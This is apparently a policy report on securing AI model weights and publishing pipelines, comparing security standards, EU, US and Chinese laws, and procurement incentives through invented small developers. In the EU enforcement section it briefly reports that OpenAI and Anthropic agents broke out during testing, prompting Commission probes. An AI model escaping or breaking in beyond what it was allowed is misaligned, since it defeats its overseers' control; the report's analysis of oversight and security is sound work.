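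The draft contains 43 controls in ten families, nearly all adapted from a catalogue published by NIST, the US standards agency. They cover only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specially designed chips, so a lab that adopted all 43 would still need many other controls. The controls are meant to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion.

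A small developer would struggle to adopt much of this even if it had the money. Under the draft, labs would negotiate security features with chipmakers while the chips are still being designed, and a company that rents a few dozen processors lacks the influence to do that.

Some of the controls also work less well for small models. One puts a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. Suppose the limit is 10 kilobytes a second, or roughly 1,700 words of English. At one byte per weight, a thief would need almost two and a half years to copy a model with 763 billion weights, the size of DeepSeek's October release, but only about nine days to copy one with 8 billion. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only when the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

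Even the frontier labs may need outside help to reach Security Level 5 (SL5). The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes their current best practice as falling short of that level. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to improve the hardware, software, staff vetting and buildings that SL5 requires.

### A baseline for everyone

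ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) applies to anyone who creates or adapts an AI model, including individuals, and to organisations that run one. It does not cover systems that academics build only for research. Its 13 principles contain 72 provisions, which range from staff training to the secure deletion of old models.

The word "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Developers shall test a model's security before release, publish a policy for reporting flaws, and keep an incident plan. They shall also release hashes of any model files they give to others. Using independent security testers is only a recommendation, so a developer can meet every requirement without letting an outsider test its systems. RAND requires outside reviews from SL2 upward.

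ETSI doesn't say which attackers a developer should be able to stop. It requires developers with confidential weights to give them "proportionate protections". One company might read this as a strong password and another as a guarded data centre, and both could claim to comply. ETSI also warns that some provisions apply less to open-source models, and refers readers to a separate guide for details.

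RAND describes a trade-off between flexible and prescriptive standards. A flexible standard suits more organisations, but a company can follow it faithfully and remain insecure. A prescriptive standard is clearer, but it may lead a company to focus on a checklist instead of its own weak points.

| Standard | Whom it covers | What it asks for | How a claim is checked | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
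| RAND's security levels | Developers of frontier models with secret weights | Controls matched to five groups of attackers | No set method | Guidance since 2024 |
| RAND's levels for methods | Frontier developers with secret techniques | Further controls, mainly on who knows what | No set method | Guidance since 2026 |
| *SL5 Standard* | Frontier labs | 43 controls that take years to prepare | The lab's own security chief or site manager approves its secure areas | First draft, March 2026 |
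| EN 304 223 | Nearly all developers, and organisations that run AI systems | 72 requirements and recommendations | A companion ETSI document explains how to assess a system | European standard since December 2025 |

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw standards that conflicted with it. Adoption doesn't make the standard compulsory. The catalogue entry for the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation as the standard's basis. A law or a customer's contract could still require a developer to follow it.

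### Two developers with 40 employees

Larkfield and Tidewell are two invented companies. Each has 40 employees, rents its computers from a large cloud company and has no full-time security specialist. Larkfield trains a closed model that reads contracts, and sells access to it. Tidewell trains a model of similar ability and publishes the weights on Hugging Face.

Larkfield and Tidewell should both start by buying security products rather than building their own. RAND gives this advice at SL1 because a company with little to spend is more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix old ones when it builds its own. A large cloud company already guards its buildings and offers tools for managing logins, but Larkfield and Tidewell still have to use those tools properly. Hardware security keys for every employee would be a good early purchase.

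Larkfield should then find every copy of its weights. If 15 engineers each keep a copy on their laptops, a thief has 15 places to try and the company may never notice the theft. Moving the weights to a few monitored servers is an SL2 control, and many later controls depend on it. The main drawback is inconvenience. Larkfield should also limit how many requests each customer can make, to make it harder to rebuild the model from its answers.

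Tidewell's most urgent task is protecting its Hugging Face publishing token, so that no intruder can replace the model. RAND's levels are a poor guide here because they concern theft. Tidewell should require two people to approve each release, keep the token off ordinary laptops, and sign every file. ETSI's requirement to release hashes helps, but if Tidewell lists the hashes only on the model's page, an intruder could change them along with the files.

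Until Tidewell publishes its weights, it has to protect them much as Larkfield does, because a thief who copied them early could release a version that had not yet been safety tested. After publication, several controls serve a different purpose.

| Control | Larkfield's closed model | Tidewell's model after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the weights on a few monitored servers | Needed for as long as the weights are secret | No purpose, except for the next model |
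| Limiting how fast data can leave | Slows theft, though less for a small model | No purpose, except for the next model |
| Limiting each customer's requests | Makes copying through answers harder | Only controls cost and abuse on Tidewell's own service |
| Protecting the weights while a processor uses them | Makes theft by the cloud company's staff harder | No purpose for the weights, but similar hardware can protect customers' prompts |
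| Requiring two people to approve sensitive actions | Makes theft by an employee harder | Makes it harder for one employee to tamper with the next release |
| Publishing hashes and signatures | Little use to customers, who never receive the files | Lets users detect altered copies |

Neither company should follow the order of RAND's levels too strictly. At SL1, RAND tells developers to check a program's reputation before using it, but Trivy and LiteLLM would both have passed that check in early March 2026. RAND doesn't call for a list of all the software in use until SL3, or for SLSA Level 3 build records until SL4, which is meant to defend against state-backed attackers. TeamPCP has since used supply-chain attacks against companies of every size, so small developers need a software list and pinned versions much earlier than RAND's order suggests. RAND expected its lists to need correction.

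Neither ETSI's standard nor the SL5 draft estimates costs, but some controls imply a minimum number of staff. SL2 calls for qualified security staff to be available at all times. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Allowing for holidays and illness, that rises to about five people, an eighth of the workforce. An on-call rota or an outside monitoring service would be far cheaper, and these are the only realistic options for either company.

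Larkfield could probably meet parts of SL3. It could restrict access to its weights and require two people to approve any copy. It would find it harder to pay an elite outside team to attack its systems, or to hire people who have dealt with the most persistent attackers.

SL4 is out of reach for both. Among other things, it requires audits of the source code behind the company's hardware and staff who can find unknown flaws in software. The SL5 draft requires two people with the highest level of vetting to be present in secure areas at all times. Staffing one such area around the clock would take more than eight people, a fifth of the company.

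### One baseline, or more for stronger models?

RAND meant its security levels to let protection increase with the danger a model poses. Someone who stole Larkfield's contract reader could use it only to read contracts, so making Larkfield defend it against foreign intelligence agencies would waste money and might bankrupt the company. Weights that could help someone build a biological weapon would justify far more protection.

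But a supplier can do a lot of damage without making a capable model. The flagged model with 655,000 downloads was only a text classifier, and LiteLLM isn't a model at all. Rules based only on capability would miss both. A common baseline would cover them and let customers compare suppliers on the same terms.

A common baseline is difficult to set because many suppliers are very small. ETSI's definition of a developer includes a hobbyist who uploads one adapter, and hobbyists are unlikely to write an incident plan or run a training programme. A baseline that worked for them could require little more than protecting the account, using a safe file format, and stating which model the adapter was built on. More requirements could apply as downloads grow, since a popular file can harm more people.

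Requirements based on capability may also come to cover small developers that can't meet them, as training takes less computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a model that needs $100 million of computing today would need about $1.6 million in four years, even if computing itself got no cheaper. A company like Larkfield could then train a model that once called for SL4 but have no means of providing that level of security.

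By then, however, stealing Larkfield's model might add little danger, because other developers would probably have published equally capable models. Regulators could lower the requirement once an ability became widely available, but they would have to judge this carefully, since the same reasoning could excuse each small increase in danger.

Open weights make a rule based on capability harder to design. Demanding SL4 protection for a model would make little sense if its developer could then publish the weights. RAND suggests basing the decision to publish on whether the model's risks justify controlling access to it. Any rule that requires strong secrecy for dangerous models therefore also has to restrict their publication.

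A baseline and rising requirements address different harms, so it makes sense to use both. Every supplier needs to protect its accounts, software and customer data, and this matters more as more people rely on the supplier. How well a developer should guard unpublished weights depends on what the model can do.

### What counts as proof?

The blog post *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, but Brundage (2026) argues that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether the leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. Larkfield's customers would have the same problem judging its claims, probably with less public information.

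The cheapest form of assurance is self-declaration, where a company states that it meets a standard. Even the SL5 draft relies on self-declaration for secure buildings, which a government accreditor would normally approve. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether a company's approval of its own building provides meaningful assurance.

An outside auditor can certify that a company has a working process for finding risks, choosing controls and reviewing them. ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known standard for this kind of certification, covers how an organisation manages information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 takes a similar approach to managing AI. A certificate may show, for example, that someone is responsible for cancelling leaked keys, but it doesn't show that an attacker would fail. The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so Tidewell's customers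 should check that it includes the release process and not just the office.

In adversarial testing, a company pays skilled people to try to break in. The result is the most direct evidence of the three, though it shows only what one team could do in the time it had. A new flaw or a careless change can make it outdated within days.

There is little evidence that any of these standards reduces breaches. ETSI's standard and the SL5 draft include none, and RAND relies largely on its experts' judgement. RAND cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies could penetrate critical infrastructure, and concludes that existing requirements and resources don't reliably keep states out. That conclusion is little help in judging whether similar requirements would stop ordinary criminals.

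The case for testing is somewhat stronger, because RAND reports that hired testers regularly find flaws an attacker could use, and fixing those flaws should make breaches less likely. Comparing certified and uncertified companies would be less informative than it sounds, since a company that pays for a certificate probably cared more about security to begin with.

Customers learn more from a proof of security when more insecure companies would fail to get it. Suppose half of all small developers have weak security. If 95% of the weak ones and all of the strong ones would declare that they comply with a standard, a declaration lowers the chance that a developer is weak from 50% to 49%. If a test catches 80% of the weak ones and wrongly fails 10% of the strong ones, a pass lowers that chance from 50% to 18%. A certificate's value likewise depends on how many weak companies the auditors turn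 away.

A 40-person company can't afford the kind of testing RAND describes at SL3, but it could pay for a few days of testing aimed at its main risk. Larkfield's main risk is theft of its model weights, and Tidewell's is that someone publishes an altered model under the company's name.

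## Which developers do the laws reach?

The EU and California already require some AI developers to secure their models, and laws in New York and Illinois will add further requirements. Whether these laws apply to a developer depends mainly on the computing power used to train its model, its revenue, or both. The EU's AI Act has the broadest reach, because it can cover a foreign company with modest revenue that publishes its model's weights. These laws usually don't require small developers, or companies that fine-tune someone else's model, to keep a model secure.

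### The EU's two thresholds

The AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train.

Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also add a model below that threshold to the group, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

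A common estimate of the number of training operations is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. Each weight takes about two operations to process a token, and about four more go into working out how to adjust it.

A model with 8 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. It would count as general-purpose but fall far below the higher threshold. A model that uses 200 billion weights for each token and trains on 25 trillion tokens would need about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the higher threshold. Many of the largest models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so a model's total size can be a misleading guide to its training compute.

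Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU also has to appoint a representative within it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. None of these duties is about protecting the model.

That duty begins at the higher threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* quotes the Act as requiring developers of systemic-risk models to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. They must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act doesn't define "adequate". Its introductory text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and suggests securing the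 weights, algorithms, servers and data.

### What open models are exempt from

A developer that publishes its weights can skip two of the ordinary duties: technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. To qualify, it must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, change and share it, and publish information on the model's design and use, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page.

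Many open-weight models probably don't qualify as free and open-source, because their licences limit who may use them commercially. Mistral Medium 3.5 and the largest Qwen 3.8-Max have such licences.

The exemption never applies to systemic-risk models, so above 10²⁵ operations an open-weight developer has the same duties as a closed one, including providing adequate cybersecurity. Below that level, neither has a security duty under the Act's rules for models.

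### The Code of Practice

The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but *Article 55* requires developers of systemic-risk models who don't sign to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, each developer states which kinds of attackers it intends to stop. These must include disloyal insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state, such as criminals. The developer then chooses suitable measures, such as keeping a register of every device that holds unpublished weights, limiting access to those weights, checking the backgrounds of staff with access, and testing its defences. The Code describes this work in more detail than the Act does, but leaves the developer some choice about how to do it.

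The Code's security measures have two exceptions that matter for developers outside the frontier labs. The measures stop applying to a model when its developer publishes the weights, and they don't apply to a closed model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public.

The second exception makes sense as a rule about theft, since a thief could download the better model. But Mozilla estimates that the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so a closed developer six months behind the frontier could fall outside the Code's security measures altogether. It would still need to protect its customers' data and its publishing accounts as much as before.

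The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

A signature is limited evidence of what a company does. Mistral signed, but nearly a year later the AI Safety Index found no published safety framework from it. Mistral may have given the Commission documents that aren't public, but customers can't tell whether it did.

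### What the Commission has done with its powers

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law that postponed other parts of the AI Act, did not postpone these powers.

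Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that in extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A recall would achieve much less if the model's weights were already public.

The Commission first used its powers in late August, when it sent developers two sets of requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that one set concerned safety and security. In it, the Commission asked how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, whether outsiders evaluate them, and how developers monitor them after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Some news reports merge the two sets, giving the false impression that the Commission questioned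 30 companies about security.

The Commission hasn't named the developers that received the security questions. It left some out because it had already been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among those that received requests, though it doesn't say which kind. (The date is also uncertain. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. He is a lawyer who represents such developers.)

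The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about their agents' break-ins during testing. It asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission received both companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

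In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The report relied on unnamed sources. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies, and it had not fined anyone.

If those proceedings go ahead, the first public security cases under the Act will concern two frontier labs, both of which had disclosed serious incidents. A regulator with few investigators will tend to start with what it already knows, so a developer that discloses little may attract less attention.

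It isn't settled how far the Act covers a model still in testing. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament argue that current rules don't apply at that stage. Regnier disagrees, saying the Commission can act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's market. The wording of Article 55 gives him some support, because it covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. But the Act has exemptions for research, and any proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would probably test the limits of those exemptions.

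### The US states

California's SB 53 covers "frontier developers", which are those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's higher threshold. Frontier developers have further duties if they and their affiliates together have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds after amendments that brought it close to California's law.

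| Law | Who has the fullest duties | Main security duty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish a plan that covers the protection of unreleased weights, and follow it | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers above the same two thresholds | Publish and follow a similar plan | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
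| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers above $500 million in revenue | Undergo annual audits | Audits start in 2028 |

California requires a large developer to publish a plan describing how it stops people inside or outside the company from altering or taking its unreleased weights. The state can fine the developer up to $1 million per violation if it breaks that plan. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could comply with a modest plan, though customers and journalists would be able to read it. Because the duty covers only unreleased weights, it doesn't require developers to stop an intruder from replacing a model that is already public.

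Frontier developers with less revenue have lighter duties. They must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the law's fines apply only to large developers. A theft of weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a company might not have to tell the state if a competitor stole its unreleased model. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

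Illinois's audits may be the most useful of these measures for customers, because California relies heavily on what developers write about themselves. But the audits will apply only to companies that can easily afford them.

There is still no comparable national law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court, but such an order can't repeal a state law. His administration also began a voluntary safety review of new models in 2026. MacCarthy notes that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that many American companies use. He thinks the exclusion makes no sense for a company like Meta, which would face a review of a closed model but not of a newer version whose weights it publishes.

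The November 2026 elections may lead to a federal law. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. A bill would still need either the signature of a president who opposes most AI regulation or enough votes to override his veto.

### China

China's main rules for generative AI services date from 2023 and cover both open and closed models. They deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and put less emphasis on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour, as Özcan and colleagues observe.

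These rules apply to services for the public in mainland China. A Chinese company that runs a chatbot there must follow them, but they may not cover a model it publishes only for developers abroad. Some providers must pass a security assessment before launch, but because the rules emphasize content, a foreign customer can infer little from a pass about whether the company protects its weights or its hub account.

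### Three developers under the same laws

Three invented companies show how much depends on the thresholds.

Pinebrook is an Irish start-up with €10 million in annual revenue. It trains the 8-billion-weight model from the example above, keeps the weights secret and sells access in Europe and the United States.

Sunvale is a Chinese company with €60 million in revenue. It trains the model that needs 3 × 10²⁵ operations, runs it as a chatbot in China, and publishes the weights worldwide under a free licence.

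Brightwater is an American company with 15 employees. It fine-tunes Sunvale's model on a billion tokens of customer-service conversations and sells the result to shops in Europe and the United States.

| Duty | Pinebrook | Sunvale | Brightwater |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: technical documentation | Yes | Yes, despite the free licence | No |
| EU: copyright policy and training-data summary | Yes | Yes | No |
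| EU: cybersecurity, risk assessment and incident reports | No | Yes | No |
| California and New York: duties for frontier developers | No | No | No |
| Illinois: annual audits | No | No | No |
| China: rules for public AI services | No | Yes, for its chatbot | No |

Sunvale is the only one of the three with a legal duty to secure its model, and only the EU imposes it. The duty matters most before publication, while the weights are still secret. The Commission could fine Sunvale up to 3% of its annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since 3% of its revenue is only €1.8 million, the maximum is €15 million, a quarter of its annual revenue.

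If Sunvale's next model took more than 10²⁶ operations, the company would become a frontier developer under California's law. It would have to publish information about the model and report critical incidents. With revenue this low, it still would not need a security plan or face the law's fines.

EU law doesn't make Brightwater responsible for its modified model because the modification used too little computing power. A company that modifies another's model normally becomes responsible for the new one only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, as BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* explains. A third of Sunvale's total is 10²⁵ operations. Brightwater used about 1.2 × 10²¹, so it would need more than 8,000 times as much to pass the threshold.

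The one-third rule saves thousands of small companies from paperwork about models they barely changed, but the computing power used for a modification is a poor guide to how much it matters. Someone who removed the refusals from Sunvale's model with little computing power and uploaded the result would be as far below the threshold as Brightwater.

All three companies must still follow European data protection rules if they handle Europeans' personal data. If Brightwater instead sold a tool for screening job applicants, it would come under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Those rules apply from 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

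### Do thresholds pick the right developers?

Cost is the main argument for exempting small developers. Suppose a security programme with outside audits costs €2 million a year. That would take 20% of Pinebrook's revenue, but only 0.4% of the revenue of a company that earns €500 million. Applying the same rule to both would favour the large company and might drive the small one out of business.

Regulators also have limited time. The Commission's AI Office has about 125 staff for all its work, while hundreds of organisations publish open-weight models. If the office tried to examine every developer, it would not examine any of them well, and a security flaw in the most capable models could do the most harm.

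Computing power also has the practical advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until the model exists. The developer can then put security in place before it has any weights to steal.

A fixed computing threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for the same performance kept halving every eight months or so, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 5 × 10²⁴ in 16 months, half the EU's threshold. Its developer would no longer have an automatic duty to secure it, even though the model would be just as capable.

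Lawmakers foresaw that these definitions might need updating. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, and says in its guidance that the number is under review. It can also apply the same rules to a smaller model that proves unusually capable. California requires an annual review of its definitions, but changing them would take new legislation.

Lowering the computing-power threshold every year would bring in more small companies, many with models that are no longer exceptional. Raising it would exempt capable models that were trained efficiently. It would be better to use computing power as an early warning and base developers' duties on test results. Testing requires skilled staff and access to the models, and the Commission has had trouble getting access to some of them. The New Indian Express reports that it waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because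 of US export control orders.

Revenue is a worse measure of danger than computing power. A thief who steals a model gains the same abilities whether its developer earns €60 million or €60 billion, and a company that gives its weights away may earn very little from a model that millions of people use.

Revenue shows what a company can afford, so it is more useful for deciding how a developer should prove its security than for deciding whether it needs any. A large company could pay for an annual audit, while a smaller one with an equally capable model might have a few days of outside testing. California's two sets of duties partly follow this approach, but a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has no duty to protect its weights, which seems too lenient for a company that can afford to train such a model.

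These thresholds would not cover LiteLLM, Trivy or Mercor, because none of the three is a model developer. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant for software products sold in Europe, but its main duties don't apply until December 2027.

The laws are hardest to enforce against foreign developers. The Commission can send Sunvale questions through its European representative, but if Sunvale ignored them and had no property in Europe, a fine could be very difficult to collect. The EU can also cut a company off from its market, but that would matter much less to a company that earns its money in China and publishes its weights for free than to one that sells access in Europe. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) names DeepSeek among the companies that the AI Office will monitor.

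Even so, regulators can often reach the hubs and cloud companies that such a developer depends on. MacCarthy would go further and make compliance with American safety rules a condition of entering the US market, for both open and closed models. He argues that this would also give China a reason to cooperate. The condition would work best on companies that want American customers.

Regulators also need a way to check what foreign developers tell them. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups point out that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and ask that the EU be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. A developer that used just over 10²⁵ operations to train a model could save itself a lot of work by reporting a figure just below that. Outsiders can estimate the true figure for an open-weight model from its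 size and the amount of training data, but they usually have to rely on the developer to report how much data it used.

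## What would make lagging developers improve?

Developers with weak security are most likely to improve when a large customer, or a site they depend on, refuses to deal with them until they do. US government buyers have begun adding security requirements to AI contracts. But the Pentagon has suspended the outside checks in the scheme that its AI rules are supposed to build on, and most other measures are either voluntary or untried on AI developers.

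### Why a developer spends too little

Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of a serious breach each year. A breach would cost the developer $1 million and everyone else $9 million. The developer could halve the risk for $300,000 a year. That would prevent an average of $500,000 of harm a year, so the spending is worthwhile overall. But the developer would save only $50,000 of that, so it is $250,000 a year better off doing nothing.

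Customers could close that gap if 25 of them each paid $10,000 a year more for better security, but they would first have to know that the developer had done the work. A careless rival can promise the same security on its website, and customers who can't tell the two apart have no reason to pay either one extra. This is even harder for free packages and open-weight models, because most of their users pay nothing.

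An incentive must be worth at least $250,000 a year to this developer to change its mind. A contract with that much profit would be enough if the buyer required the security measures. So would a grant of that size, or a law that made the developer pay for $5 million of other people's losses after a breach.

| Measure | What it changes for the developer | Who pays at first | Whom it tends to miss |
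|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement rules | It can lose a contract | The supplier, which may raise its price | Developers that don't sell to that buyer |
| Hub and cloud rules | It can lose access to users | The hub or cloud company, and developers in time | Files that people share elsewhere |
| Independent audits | Customers can believe its claims | The developer | Developers that can't afford an audit |
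| Incident sharing | It hears about attacks sooner | Companies that report | Companies that don't notice their own breaches |
| Shared tools and grants | Security costs it less | Governments or industry groups | Developers with nobody to use the tools |
| Liability | It bears some of other people's losses | The developer or its insurer | Companies with little money, or outside the courts' reach |
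| Voluntary pledges | It can lose its reputation | The developer | Companies that don't sign |

### The Pentagon as a customer

The National Defense Authorization Act is the annual law that sets US defence policy. Section 1513 of the act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write security standards for the AI it buys and then make its contractors follow them. The standards must address risks including disloyal staff, poisoned training data, tampering and theft, and must cover source code, training data and methods as well as model weights (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025).

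Protection has to match the damage that theft or tampering could do. For the most capable systems, it should be similar to what the government gives its own national security systems.

The duties will fall on any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under a Pentagon contract. They would cover a small firm that fine-tunes a model for the army, but not a developer that publishes weights and never signs a contract. If a contractor builds on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, only the contractor has to meet the standards. It can check and guard its own copy, but it can't make Alibaba protect the account used to publish the next version.

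Section 1513 also requires the Pentagon to weigh better security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that the department is generally more tolerant of AI risks than Congress was in this act, although the two seem to agree on cybersecurity.

Congress set no deadline for the standards. It asked only for a progress update by 16 June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). That date has passed, as the Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets* pointed out, and it isn't clear whether Congress received the update. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published the standards or a contract rule based on them.

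Narrower rules took effect sooner. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September 2026, Pentagon teams writing proprietary software may use only AI tools that meet the department's AI security guide and have its formal approval. They must also record which models and versions they used.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has a new contract clause that took effect on 19 October. It applies when the government buys a system built around a language model and that model will handle government data. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the contractor must report incidents and changes to the model, and pass some duties on to subcontractors that handle the data. The contractor remains responsible even when another company controls the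 model.

A contractor in that position has good reason to choose a developer that will tell it about break-ins. The clause could therefore influence developers that have never sold to the government. It will probably work less well for open-weight models. The contractor will know when its own copy changes, but it may have no agreement with the developer and so no right to hear about a breach at the developer.

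### The scheme that AI security is supposed to extend

Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to build on its existing security schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive information the government has shared with them. As under section 1513, companies that fall short can't win the contract. The main difference is that section 1513 also covers the risk that someone has tampered with the product being bought.

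The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) began with the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2020, and the Pentagon did not finish the rules until autumn 2025. If section 1513 took as long, contractors would not face its full requirements until about 2031.

CMMC's first phase relies mainly on contractors assessing themselves. The second phase, due to start on 10 November 2026, would have brought in outside assessors, but the Pentagon suspended it in July after complaints about the cost to small and medium-sized companies. Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026) reported that more than 1,100 responses followed, over half of them supporting the pause. Under a September memo, contracting officers were to remove outside assessments from contracts and keep the self-assessments. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD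 with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October.

The pause is a rough test of what companies do when the government pauses a requirement. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that 78.2% of surveyed defence contractors were still working towards certification or already had it, while 21.9% had delayed or slowed down. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells CMMC assessments, and contractors that care about certification were probably more likely to answer. The 78.2% also includes companies certified before the pause, so it doesn't show how many would have started without a requirement.

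Only 23.3% of the prime contractors surveyed, the companies that deal with the Pentagon directly, said they were relaxing the outside-assessment requirement for their subcontractors, and 39.5% had not decided. A large customer may keep asking for evidence after the government has stopped, and a subcontractor that wants the work still has to supply it.

Crowell & Moring expects the Pentagon's AI rules to influence security standards well beyond defence, because the department buys so much. The rules are more likely to have that effect on hosts and closed developers, which can also sell the same secured service to customers such as banks, than on developers that give their weights away, which have less to gain.

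### Excluding developers by name

Section 1532 of the same act bars certain suppliers regardless of their security. It orders the Pentagon to remove any AI developed by DeepSeek, by its parent, the Chinese investment firm High Flyer, or by any company that High Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least a 20% stake in. Contractors may not use that AI on Pentagon work either. The Pentagon can grant exceptions for research, testing, counterterrorism and critical missions.

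The law is much weaker on other companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, requiring the Pentagon only to "consider" guidance against those it thought dangerous. The wording in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532* supports this narrower reading, which Kraus also gives, although some summaries, including the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) and Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*, describe these companies' AI as banned too. So the act doesn't by itself stop a contractor from using Qwen, even though far more people build on Qwen than on DeepSeek's models.

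Open weights also make the ban harder to apply. A compressed copy of DeepSeek's October model is presumably still AI "developed by" DeepSeek, even if someone else compressed it. The text doesn't say whether the ban covers a model that an American company has retrained from DeepSeek's weights. A contractor would also have to know that a product it had bought contained such a model, and many suppliers don't disclose this.

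### What hubs and clouds could require

A model hub can influence developers who don't sell to governments. Hugging Face already flags suspicious files, but people still use many of the flagged models. It could block a flagged file until the publisher explained it or converted it to a safer format, though it would need a quick way to correct false alarms.

Hugging Face could apply stricter rules only to the roughly 44,000 repositories that account for nearly all downloads. It could require their owners to log in with hardware security keys, sign every file and have a second person approve each new version. Checking each repository for an hour a year would take about 24 full-time employees.

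Besides tightening its login rules, a hub would have to replace publishing passwords with short-lived ones that work only from an approved release process. PyPI has required a second login factor from everyone who publishes there since 2024, but the attackers who tampered with LiteLLM in March 2026 had a stolen publishing password, so they didn't have to log in.

Hubs also have weak incentives to be strict, since they don't bear most of the harm from a bad upload and they compete for developers. A very strict hub might lose small publishers to a rival, but popular developers would find it harder to leave because their users look for models on that hub.

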